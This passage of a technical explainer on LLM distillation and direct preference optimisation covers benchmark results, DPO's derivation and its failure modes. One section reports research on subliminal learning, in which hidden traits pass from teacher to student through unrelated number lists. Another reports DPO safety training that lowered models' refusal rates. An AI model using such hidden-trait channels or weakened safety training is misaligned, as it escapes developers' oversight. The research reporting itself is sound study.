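| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

Every answer on the AIME is a whole number, so a confident tone can't raise a model's score. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested the two smallest students and their base models, and found that distillation had raised AIME scores from 11.3 to 28.7 and from 20.7 to 52.3.

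DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning at 32 billion parameters. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without traces from R1, the base model reached 47.0 on the AIME, while the student distilled from the same base model reached 72.6. The student therefore gained something from R1's traces that the reinforcement learning run had not produced.

In the table, the smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on GPQA, where guessing alone gets about 25%. This suggests that its way of working had improved far more than its knowledge of science. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the two smallest students started from versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) interprets the figures similarly. It estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute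 needed several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH, and adds that OpenAI's "mini" models also tend to be weak at recalling facts.

This contradicts Gudibande and colleagues less directly than it may seem to. They had said that imitation could work if it was targeted, used far more data, or started from a better base model, and DeepSeek's student models had all three advantages. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text, 27 times the largest set in the 2023 experiments. Fully open projects have since used even more data. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set contains 20 billion tokens, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

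### Why a full trace carries more than a final answer

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it carries at most ten bits. A student model trained only on the answer 809 to a puzzle about counters would learn the answer to that one puzzle but see no example of how to reach it. It would also have to fit the whole solution into the few steps of computation before the first digit. A trace of 10,000 tokens gives it 10,000 predictions to learn from, including the decisions to try small cases and look for a pattern. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) points out that a trace also shows which facts matter and how they connect, which a bare conclusion does not. A bad trace can connect facts incorrectly.

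Writing out the steps also changes what the model can compute, because it makes another pass through the network for each new token, and each pass can build on everything written so far. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% using 711 tokens. Many short attempts are a poor substitute for a long one, as taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3 to 13.4.

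Style is harder to separate from ability in reasoning traces than in chat answers, where features such as bulleted lists only affect presentation. A word such as "wait" in a trace can change everything that follows. Muennighoff and colleagues asked their student model how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry", and it was about to finish with the answer two. They blocked the marker that ends its reasoning and inserted "Wait" instead. The model then reread the question, counted again and answered three. Imitating the habit of pausing to recheck is in a sense imitating style, but it produces more correct answers.

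*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) provides some evidence that students can learn from a teacher's reasoning where to branch off and explore an alternative. Its method stops the teacher when its reasoning stalls, cuts the trace back to an earlier point and inserts a hint before the teacher continues. The students were trained on these edited traces.

### A thousand examples and two readings

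Muennighoff and colleagues raised a student model's maths score with only 1,000 reasoning traces. They started with 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a trace for each. They then chose 1,000, mostly questions that two Qwen models had failed to solve, covering 50 subject areas and favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Its AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0, and to 56.7 when the team inserted "Wait" to prolong its reasoning. Only 53.6% of the traces reached the right answer, which is consistent with the student learning a procedure more than a set of results.

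In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on even fewer examples, 817 problems with carefully chosen solutions, and its AIME score rose from 16.5 to 57.1. They selected the problems from tens of millions of candidates, with help from R1 and other reasoning models, and examined the solutions by hand.

The two papers report scores of 26.7 and 16.5 for the same untrained model on the same test, the AIME. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the teams sampled answers differently. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports scores from 60 to 80 across repeated runs of R1's 32-billion-parameter student. Gains of 20 points or more hold despite this much noise, but smaller differences may not. Training on all 59,000 of the *s1* examples gave 53.3, against 50.0 for the chosen 1,000 under the same test conditions. The 95% interval for the difference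 ran from −13 to +20 points, so the result is weak support for the claim that the other 58,000 added nothing.

Both teams concluded that the ability was already in the base model and that fine-tuning activated it. Ye and colleagues tested this by training Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. This model has the same architecture and size but saw less and poorer mathematical text in pretraining, and it scored only 10.0 on the AIME. The 817 solutions are unlikely to have taught any model competition mathematics from scratch, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining.

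However, all of these results are also consistent with the view that ability transfers. The student could not reliably solve most of the problems before training and could solve over half of them afterwards, using a procedure it had learned from other models' traces. Qwen1.5's failure may only mean that a student needs some preparation to benefit from such traces. The content of the traces also mattered. When Ye and colleagues trained models on better and worse solutions to the same 500 problems, the AIME scores differed by about 15 points, which is more than one would expect if training only activated an ability the model already had. To decide between the two readings, one would need to know whether the base model could already reach the answers given enough attempts, which a later section discusses.

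The results for small students are harder to explain as the activation of existing ability alone. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models trained on the 1,000 *s1* examples with DeepSeek's distilled models. At 1.5 billion parameters, the *s1*-trained model scored 42.6 on MATH and the distilled model scored 81.8. At 32 billion, the scores were 87.0 and 91.4. On the AIME, the gap was large even at 14 billion parameters, where the scores were 23.3 and 58.6. The teachers and starting models also differed, so the gaps can't be attributed to the amount of data alone. But if a small model does have latent ability, training on a thousand examples is not an effective way to bring it out.

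### Which parts of the hypothesis have survived

The claim that a small set is enough has fared worst. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned several families of models on increasing amounts of data and found that accuracy P followed a power law in the number of examples D:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

The constant b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, every doubling of the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.15, until the score approached its ceiling. Mathematics, coding and questions that need several steps followed such curves closely, while instruction following was less regular. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) notes in its summary of that work that formatting levelled off after about 100 examples. Its own experiments with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model show a similar division, as a little SFT taught the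 form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. Both findings are compatible with the claim about pretraining. In the 2024 experiments, better base models stayed ahead after fine-tuning and gained more from additional data.

Other work examines what post-training changes. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can gain from changes to its final layer alone, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. Such changes were enough to make answers safer and less toxic, but they left a gap on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly argues that chat training mostly affects a narrow band of stylistic tokens and that reasoning may go deeper.

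Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that these critics use poor definitions. They see no reason why only changes to the last layer should count as superficial, and propose measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, the complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help:

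$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

The program has to contain any prompt, training examples or new parameters it uses. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for the shortest programs they could find. Without adaptation, the three base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much as a paragraph of text, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program that short can't hold much arithmetic, so most of the ability must have been in the base model already.

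The new definition is clearer than the old one but harder to refute, because it sets no limit on how long a program may be or how low a score may fall before the hypothesis fails. The same experiments are also consistent with post-training adding something. No program the team found raised the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, above 58.4% on GSM8K, while the post-trained version reached 82.8%. The post-training data included GSM8K's training questions, which may explain part of the gap. GSM8K also tests school arithmetic, which is much easier than the AIME, where the gains from distillation were most striking.

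The sceptics' strongest claim is therefore their first, that a student's base model limits how much it can learn from a teacher. Their conclusion that imitation adds only style holds reasonably well when the student is trained on chat answers, but poorly when it is trained on long reasoning traces.

### Refusals, names and hidden traits

Student models also inherit traits that nobody meant to teach, some of which are welcome. The 2023 imitation models became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they learned from those answers to decline certain requests.

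Some Chinese open-weight models have told users that they are Claude, Anthropic's model. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explains this as a by-product of next-token training, in which a student model learns clusters of tokens that appear regularly in the teacher's output. The Olmo 3 team's filter for mentions of other developers guards against this.

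Such a filter works only on traits visible in the text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They found it when teacher and student shared a base model. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded every output that contained anything except numbers and separators. Then they fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked about its favourite animal.

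The effect was real but fragile. Nief and colleagues trained the student with LoRA, whose added parameters change each frozen matrix W₀ of the original model as follows:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank r sets the size of the two thin matrices B and A, and therefore how much the addition can express, while α scales it. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Training raised this to 20.8% at rank 8 and 50.4% at rank 32, but to only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the team trained all the parameters, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing text placed before a user's message. The rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers when the team removed the system prompt used in training. With a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing, the figure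 reached 97.9%.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. They could not check whether this also holds for the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found subliminal learning, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The danger is probably small for most community distillation, since the teacher and student usually come from different families, such as DeepSeek and Qwen. It is greater for developers who train a model on data generated by a copy of the same model, particularly if they use LoRA. These developers should test the trained model under the system prompt used in training, because a test under a different prompt could miss an inherited trait.

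## Direct preference optimisation: the loss and what it does

Supervised fine-tuning gives a student model no examples of bad answers to avoid, however good the teacher is. Preference pairs include such examples, but RLHF, the established way to train on them, needed a reward model, a critic and constant sampling. *Direct Preference Optimization*, published by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues in May 2023, pursues the same goal with one loss computed on a fixed set of pairs. Its derivation combines the two formulas behind RLHF to eliminate the reward model.

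### From comparisons to a loss

One of the two formulas is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden quality score r(x, y). If e raised to that score is the answer's strength, each answer wins in proportion to its share of the total strength:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

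An answer with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the first exponential gives the σ formula used to train InstructGPT's reward model.

The other formula is the RLHF objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For one prompt, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

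Suppose a developer could set the probability of every answer freely. Dividing the expression by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), the two terms merge into the logarithm of π divided by π_ref·e^(r/β). That denominator is not yet a set of probabilities, because it doesn't add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its own total, Z(x), fixes this:

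$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Its probabilities are those of the reference model, scaled up for answers with high rewards.

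The formula can also be used to calculate the effect of β. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy gives the better answer a probability of 52.5% when β = 10, 73% when β = 1, and 88% when β = 0.5.

Nobody can use this formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens alone. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

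$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains is the difference between two log-ratios, which a computer can calculate easily. The last step replaces the unknown best policy π* with the model in training, π_θ, and takes the negative logarithm of the probability it implies for the recorded choice:

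$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the chosen answer, y_l the rejected one, π_ref the frozen reference model (normally the SFT model) and h_θ an answer's log-ratio. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. Researchers call β times h_θ the implicit reward of an answer, and the difference between the two implicit rewards the margin. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that dropping Z(x) loses no generality, because adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

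### One pair, worked through

For each pair, the program needs four log-probabilities, one for each answer under each model. Before training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the margin is zero, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training then changes the log-probabilities as follows, with β = 0.1.

| | Reference model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
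| Chosen answer | −50 | −48 | +2 |
| Rejected answer | −40 | −43 | −3 |

The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.622, the loss falls to −log 0.622, or 0.474. The chosen answer is now about 7 times as probable as before, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. When β is small, large changes in probability like these typically reduce the loss only modestly. Predicting the recorded choice with 90% probability requires a margin of 2.2, which means a difference between the log-ratios of 22 at β = 0.1 and 4.4 at β = 0.5.

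The gradient shows how each pair changes the model. It lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises when that parameter increases, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

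The bracket pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. The σ term in front is a weight equal to the probability that the implicit rewards currently assign to the wrong choice. It starts at 0.5 and is 0.38 after the training in the example. A pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 4 has a weight of only 0.02, and one it ranks wrongly by 2 has 0.88, so training concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler loss without the weight could make the model's text degenerate. Such a loss could keep pushing rejected answers down indefinitely, because a log-probability has no lower limit.

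The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 2 and the rejected answer's by 7, the loss would still be 0.474. Falls of this kind are common in practice, as the next section explains.

The table also shows that the loss can fall while the model still favours the rejected answer. The rejected answer was far more probable at the start, and after training it is still about 150 times as probable as the chosen one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, prove that DPO can settle in such a state when the reference model disagrees strongly enough with the labels. They conclude that the derivation depends on a hidden assumption that the best policy prefers the answers people prefer, but the algebra above does not need this assumption. As they acknowledge, the best policy for RLHF would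 also favour the rejected answer in such a case, because the KL penalty outweighs the reward. The problem therefore comes mainly from the objective that the two methods share.

### What the derivation assumes

Bradley–Terry gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent circular preferences. If people prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for tone and C to A for brevity, no set of scores fits. The model also treats choices as noisy, but a typical dataset records only one choice per pair, which looks the same whether 75% or 100% of people would have made it. For such a pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero. Yang, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which the implicit rewards grew without limit and even chosen answers ended up with almost no probability. A larger β reduces how far the model must move for a given margin, but developers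 still have to stop training early enough.

The pairs also have to cover the answers the model might give. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives equal probability, and the dataset only compares A with B. The loss then depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. A model with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 therefore has the same loss as one with 0.06, 0.03 and 0.91, although the second usually gives C, which nobody has judged. RLHF would distinguish them because it samples from the model during training, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.20 for the first and 0.74 for the second. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves more generally that DPO has no performance guarantee when the data don't cover all the possible answers.

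Real data never cover everything. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both answers from the reference model or, if the pairs came from elsewhere, first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers so that it resembles their source. Many projects use pairs written by other models, including closed ones. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out that this practice undermines several proposed fixes, which need either the probabilities that the model that wrote the answers assigned to them or a starting model close to that model. They add that the loss on held-out pairs is an unreliable signal for when to stop training, because it is only loosely related to the quality of what the model writes.

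Finally, the derivation assumes that training can reach the best policy. It treats every answer's probability as freely adjustable, but in a real model all answers share the same parameters, so raising one answer's probability can lower another's. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example of how this can reduce the average reward. Three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single parameter, which raises the first answer's probability whenever it lowers the second's. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. To fit them, DPO raises the first answer's probability, which lowers that of the second, the best of the three. With β = 2, the probabilities move from a third each to about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.88.

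This happens even with unlimited data that follow Bradley–Terry perfectly. RLHF would have moved the parameter the other way, because it maximises the average reward directly. A model with billions of parameters is much more flexible than one with a single parameter, so the example shows that DPO can make a model worse, but not how often it does.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters, which were small even in 2023. In the first task, GPT-2 Large had to continue the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the team could measure how well each method optimised it. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six possible pairs from each set. Across 22 training runs, they recorded the reward and the KL divergence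 after every 100 steps. DPO earned the most reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. Both methods had the same objective, so DPO was the better optimiser on this task, at least against the PPO implementations they tried.

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using human preferences from an earlier project. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. With sampling randomness set to the best level for each method, DPO won 61% of comparisons and PPO won 57%. PPO's results worsened much more than DPO's as sampling became more random. The same models then summarised news articles, which they had not seen in training, and DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO 26%.

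People also compared DPO's and PPO's summaries of Reddit posts directly and preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when instructed to judge only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when instructed to consider concision too. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, which was only 65% of the time in this comparison. DPO's advantage over PPO was therefore real but modest, and the wording of the judge's prompt could reverse it.

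For the third task, dialogue, the team fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the chosen answers in Anthropic's public set of 170,000 conversations, then applied DPO. In comparisons scored by GPT-4, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers improved on the dataset's chosen answers. It did about as well as sampling 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest, which is far too slow for everyday use. The experiment offers little evidence about PPO, because the only available PPO model did no better than the untuned Pythia.

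### Why small groups adopted it

DPO's main attraction was that it needed relatively little compute and memory. The model doesn't generate answers during training, and the reference model's log-probabilities never change, so a program can compute them once for the whole dataset and then unload the reference model. By Srivastava and Aggarwal's count, DPO on a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes of memory with the reference model loaded, which is half as much as PPO, and no more than SFT with the reference model unloaded. The loss takes about ten lines of code, and a group can run it on any public set of preference pairs.

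Ai2 later compared the two methods on the same prompts while developing its Tülu 3 models. According to the project's technical report, *Tulu 3* (2024), PPO ran for about 28 hours on two machines and DPO for about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about fourteen times as much machine time. PPO's average scores were similar to DPO's or slightly lower. The team had done little to tune PPO or its reward model and thought that more effort might improve its results, but few small groups could put in that effort.

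Zephyr, a model from Hugging Face, made DPO popular. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral AI's base model Mistral 7B and used no human labels. They first fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the DPO stage they used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models, rated by GPT-4. They took the highest-rated answer as the chosen one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 processors.

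On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates replies in two-turn conversations on a scale of 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which had ten times as many parameters and was trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.94 and GPT-4 scored 8.99. To find out which stage mattered, Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways. In the table, AlpacaEval is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

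| Training after pretraining | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the best-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative because both use the UltraFeedback ratings. Training the model to imitate the best answers lowered its scores, while training it to prefer them to worse answers raised its MT-Bench score, so the rejected answers seem to have provided useful information that the best answers alone did not. But on AlpacaEval, DPO's gain over SFT alone was well within the margin of error. DPO without SFT failed badly because the model never properly learned the chat format and kept printing its markers.

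Zephyr's scores are better evidence of style than of ability. GPT-4 both rated the training answers and graded the tests, and the team warned that GPT-4 favours long answers and models trained on its own judgements. Zephyr remained much worse than the closed models at mathematics and coding. The project did show that a small team could run the whole procedure in an afternoon without paying any labellers.

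*Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) reports that Ai2 soon applied DPO to a 70-billion-parameter model. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 86.6 to 95.1, and its answers became 40% longer. Since GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, some of the increase may have come from length.

### Dividing by length

The loss itself is one cause of the longer answers. An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer can gain a large implicit reward from tiny changes in each token's probability. Suppose a chosen answer has 400 tokens and a rejected one has 100, and training makes every token in both about 1% more probable. The log-ratios rise by about 4 and 1, and at β = 0.1 the margin grows by about 0.3. The loss falls even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. If chosen answers are usually longer, as they often are, this effect favours length throughout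 training.

Length-normalised DPO uses the average log-ratio per token in place of the sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{h_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{h_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)$$

Here h_θ is again the log-ratio, and |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. In the example, both averages rise by 0.01 and the margin stays at zero. The normalised loss is a practical correction that no longer follows from the RLHF objective, because the terms with Z(x) would now be divided by the answers' lengths and would cancel only if those lengths were equal.

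The length-normalised form also needs a much larger β, because averages are far smaller than sums. Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and the small model in *Limite 1B* (2026) all use 5. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts an ordinary β to a normalised one by multiplying it by a typical answer length. That length is 364.5 tokens in one of its datasets, so an ordinary β of 0.05 becomes about 18. For answers of the same length, a normalised β of 5 corresponds to an ordinary β of only 0.014. The setting in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 therefore allows the model to move further from the reference than the usual ordinary β of 0.1 does.

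The evidence that normalisation helps is mixed. The Tülu 3 team compared several methods on UltraFeedback, starting from an early version of their SFT model. The table below includes SimPO, a related loss that does not use a reference model.

| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model before preference training | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
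| Standard DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Only the normalised loss improved on the starting model, but the team tried it six times and standard DPO only once. The settings also mattered more than the choice of method. With β and the learning rate unchanged, cutting training from three passes over the data to one raised the normalised version's score from 53.4 to 57.3.

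In *FuseChat-3.0* (2025), standard DPO raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 42.6 to 46.2, and length-normalised DPO raised it to 47.3, with most of the extra gain in mathematics and coding. *SimPO* (2024) found no consistent benefit from adding length normalisation to DPO. It helped significantly in only one setting, where the preference data had the strong length bias that normalisation is meant to correct. Because it adds almost no computation, normalisation is a sensible default for a group that doesn't know how biased its preference pairs are.

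Both large open recipes now use a single pass over their preference pairs. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used between 150,000 and 260,000 pairs, depending on the model, and kept β fixed while varying the learning rate and the number of pairs. Scores rose up to a point that differed by task, then fell with further training.

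## Where DPO fails and what its variants repair

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two changes in log-probability, so training can reduce it in unintended ways. Good answers can lose probability, a model can train too long on the same pairs, and answers can grow longer without getting better. Researchers have proposed dozens of modified losses to fix these problems, but it is unclear how much they improve the finished models.

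### When both answers become less likely

Suppose that, with β = 0.1, training lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 5 and the rejected answer's by 18. The margin is 0.1 × (−5 + 18) = 1.3, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.241, even though the model is now about 148 times less likely to give the answer people preferred. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so the probability taken from these two must go to other answers, and the loss doesn't control which ones. It may go to rewordings of the chosen answer, which is harmless, or to answers with the opposite meaning.

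Training on a single prompt can be enough to cause the harmful kind of shift, in which the preferred answer loses probability to its opposite. Razin and colleagues ran DPO on one prompt at a time, each asking the model to agree or disagree with a statement in one word. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small model from Ai2, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

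The cause is how a model scores words. Its final layer holds a vector for every token, and a token's score is the inner product of its vector with the model's internal state. DPO pushes that state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Because the two words mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction can cancel much of what they share, including the negative meaning. The result may point towards an unrelated or even an opposite word.

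Suppose the model gives "No", "Never" and "Yes" probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. An update raises the score of "No" by 2, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and, as a side effect, raises that of "Yes" by 5. The new probabilities are about 0.46, 0.001 and 0.54. The update has put the preferred answer, "No", much further ahead of "Never", but it has also made "Yes" the most likely answer.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar a pair looks to the model, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

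$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

H_w is the sum of the model's internal states over the chosen answer's tokens, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected answer. When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores, the chosen answers' log-probabilities fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, was almost no use for predicting these changes.

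The most worrying result came from safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two answers to each dangerous request in a set, and marked refusals as better than compliance. The model already refused most requests, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and training on them resembled training on a pair such as "No" and "Never". DPO was meant to teach the model to refuse, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate for Google's Gemma 2B fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The pairs in these datasets were unusually similar, and Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often harmless in general instruction tuning.

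One repair is DPO-Positive, which *Smaug* introduced. It adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -h_\theta(x,y_w))\,]\big)$$

Here h_θ is again an answer's log-ratio, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the first example, with λ = 5, the bracket becomes 13 − 25 = −12 and the loss rises to 1.46, so lowering the preferred answer's probability in this way no longer reduces the loss. DPO-Positive outperformed DPO on many datasets in the *Smaug* experiments, including some in which the two answers differed greatly. The project's 72-billion-parameter model was the first open model to average over 80% on Hugging Face's leaderboard, but that result depended on its base model as well as on the loss.

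A simpler repair is to keep imitating the chosen answer during DPO by adding an SFT term with weight α:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) tested this term with α = 1 in *GroupDPO*. When they trained Qwen3-4B on its own answers to maths problems, DPO's average maths score was 45.7 with the term and 43.5 without it. They also tried losses that compare a whole group of answers at once. Without the term, several of those runs improved at first and then collapsed.

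Both repairs assume that the chosen answer is worth protecting, but the labels mark it only as better than the rejected one. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, point out that if both answers in a pair are bad, a model should make both less likely. Choosing better pairs avoids this problem. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term stopped the drop, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more.

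A rejected answer usually contains good parts. A maths solution may have nine correct steps and one error, and DPO lowers the probability of all ten. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) gives each token of the rejected answer its own weight. It compares the parameter changes that would make the token more likely with those that would favour chosen answers. Where the two agree, penalising the token would undo useful learning, so the method reduces its weight. At β = 0.1 this raised the average over 11 tests only from 41.0 to 42.0. The benefit was much larger at β = 0.002, where the model trained with standard DPO lost almost all its ability and the weighted version reached 47.8, better than standard DPO at any β tested. Computing the weights took 63 hours of processor time, compared with about 40 for a training run, but later runs on the same data can reuse them.

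### Training too long on the same pairs

Over-optimisation means that the loss keeps improving while the answers get worse. Barla and colleagues ran DPO for several passes over UltraFeedback and regularly compared the model's answers with the starting model's. For every base model they tried, the win rate rose during the first few passes and then fell significantly.

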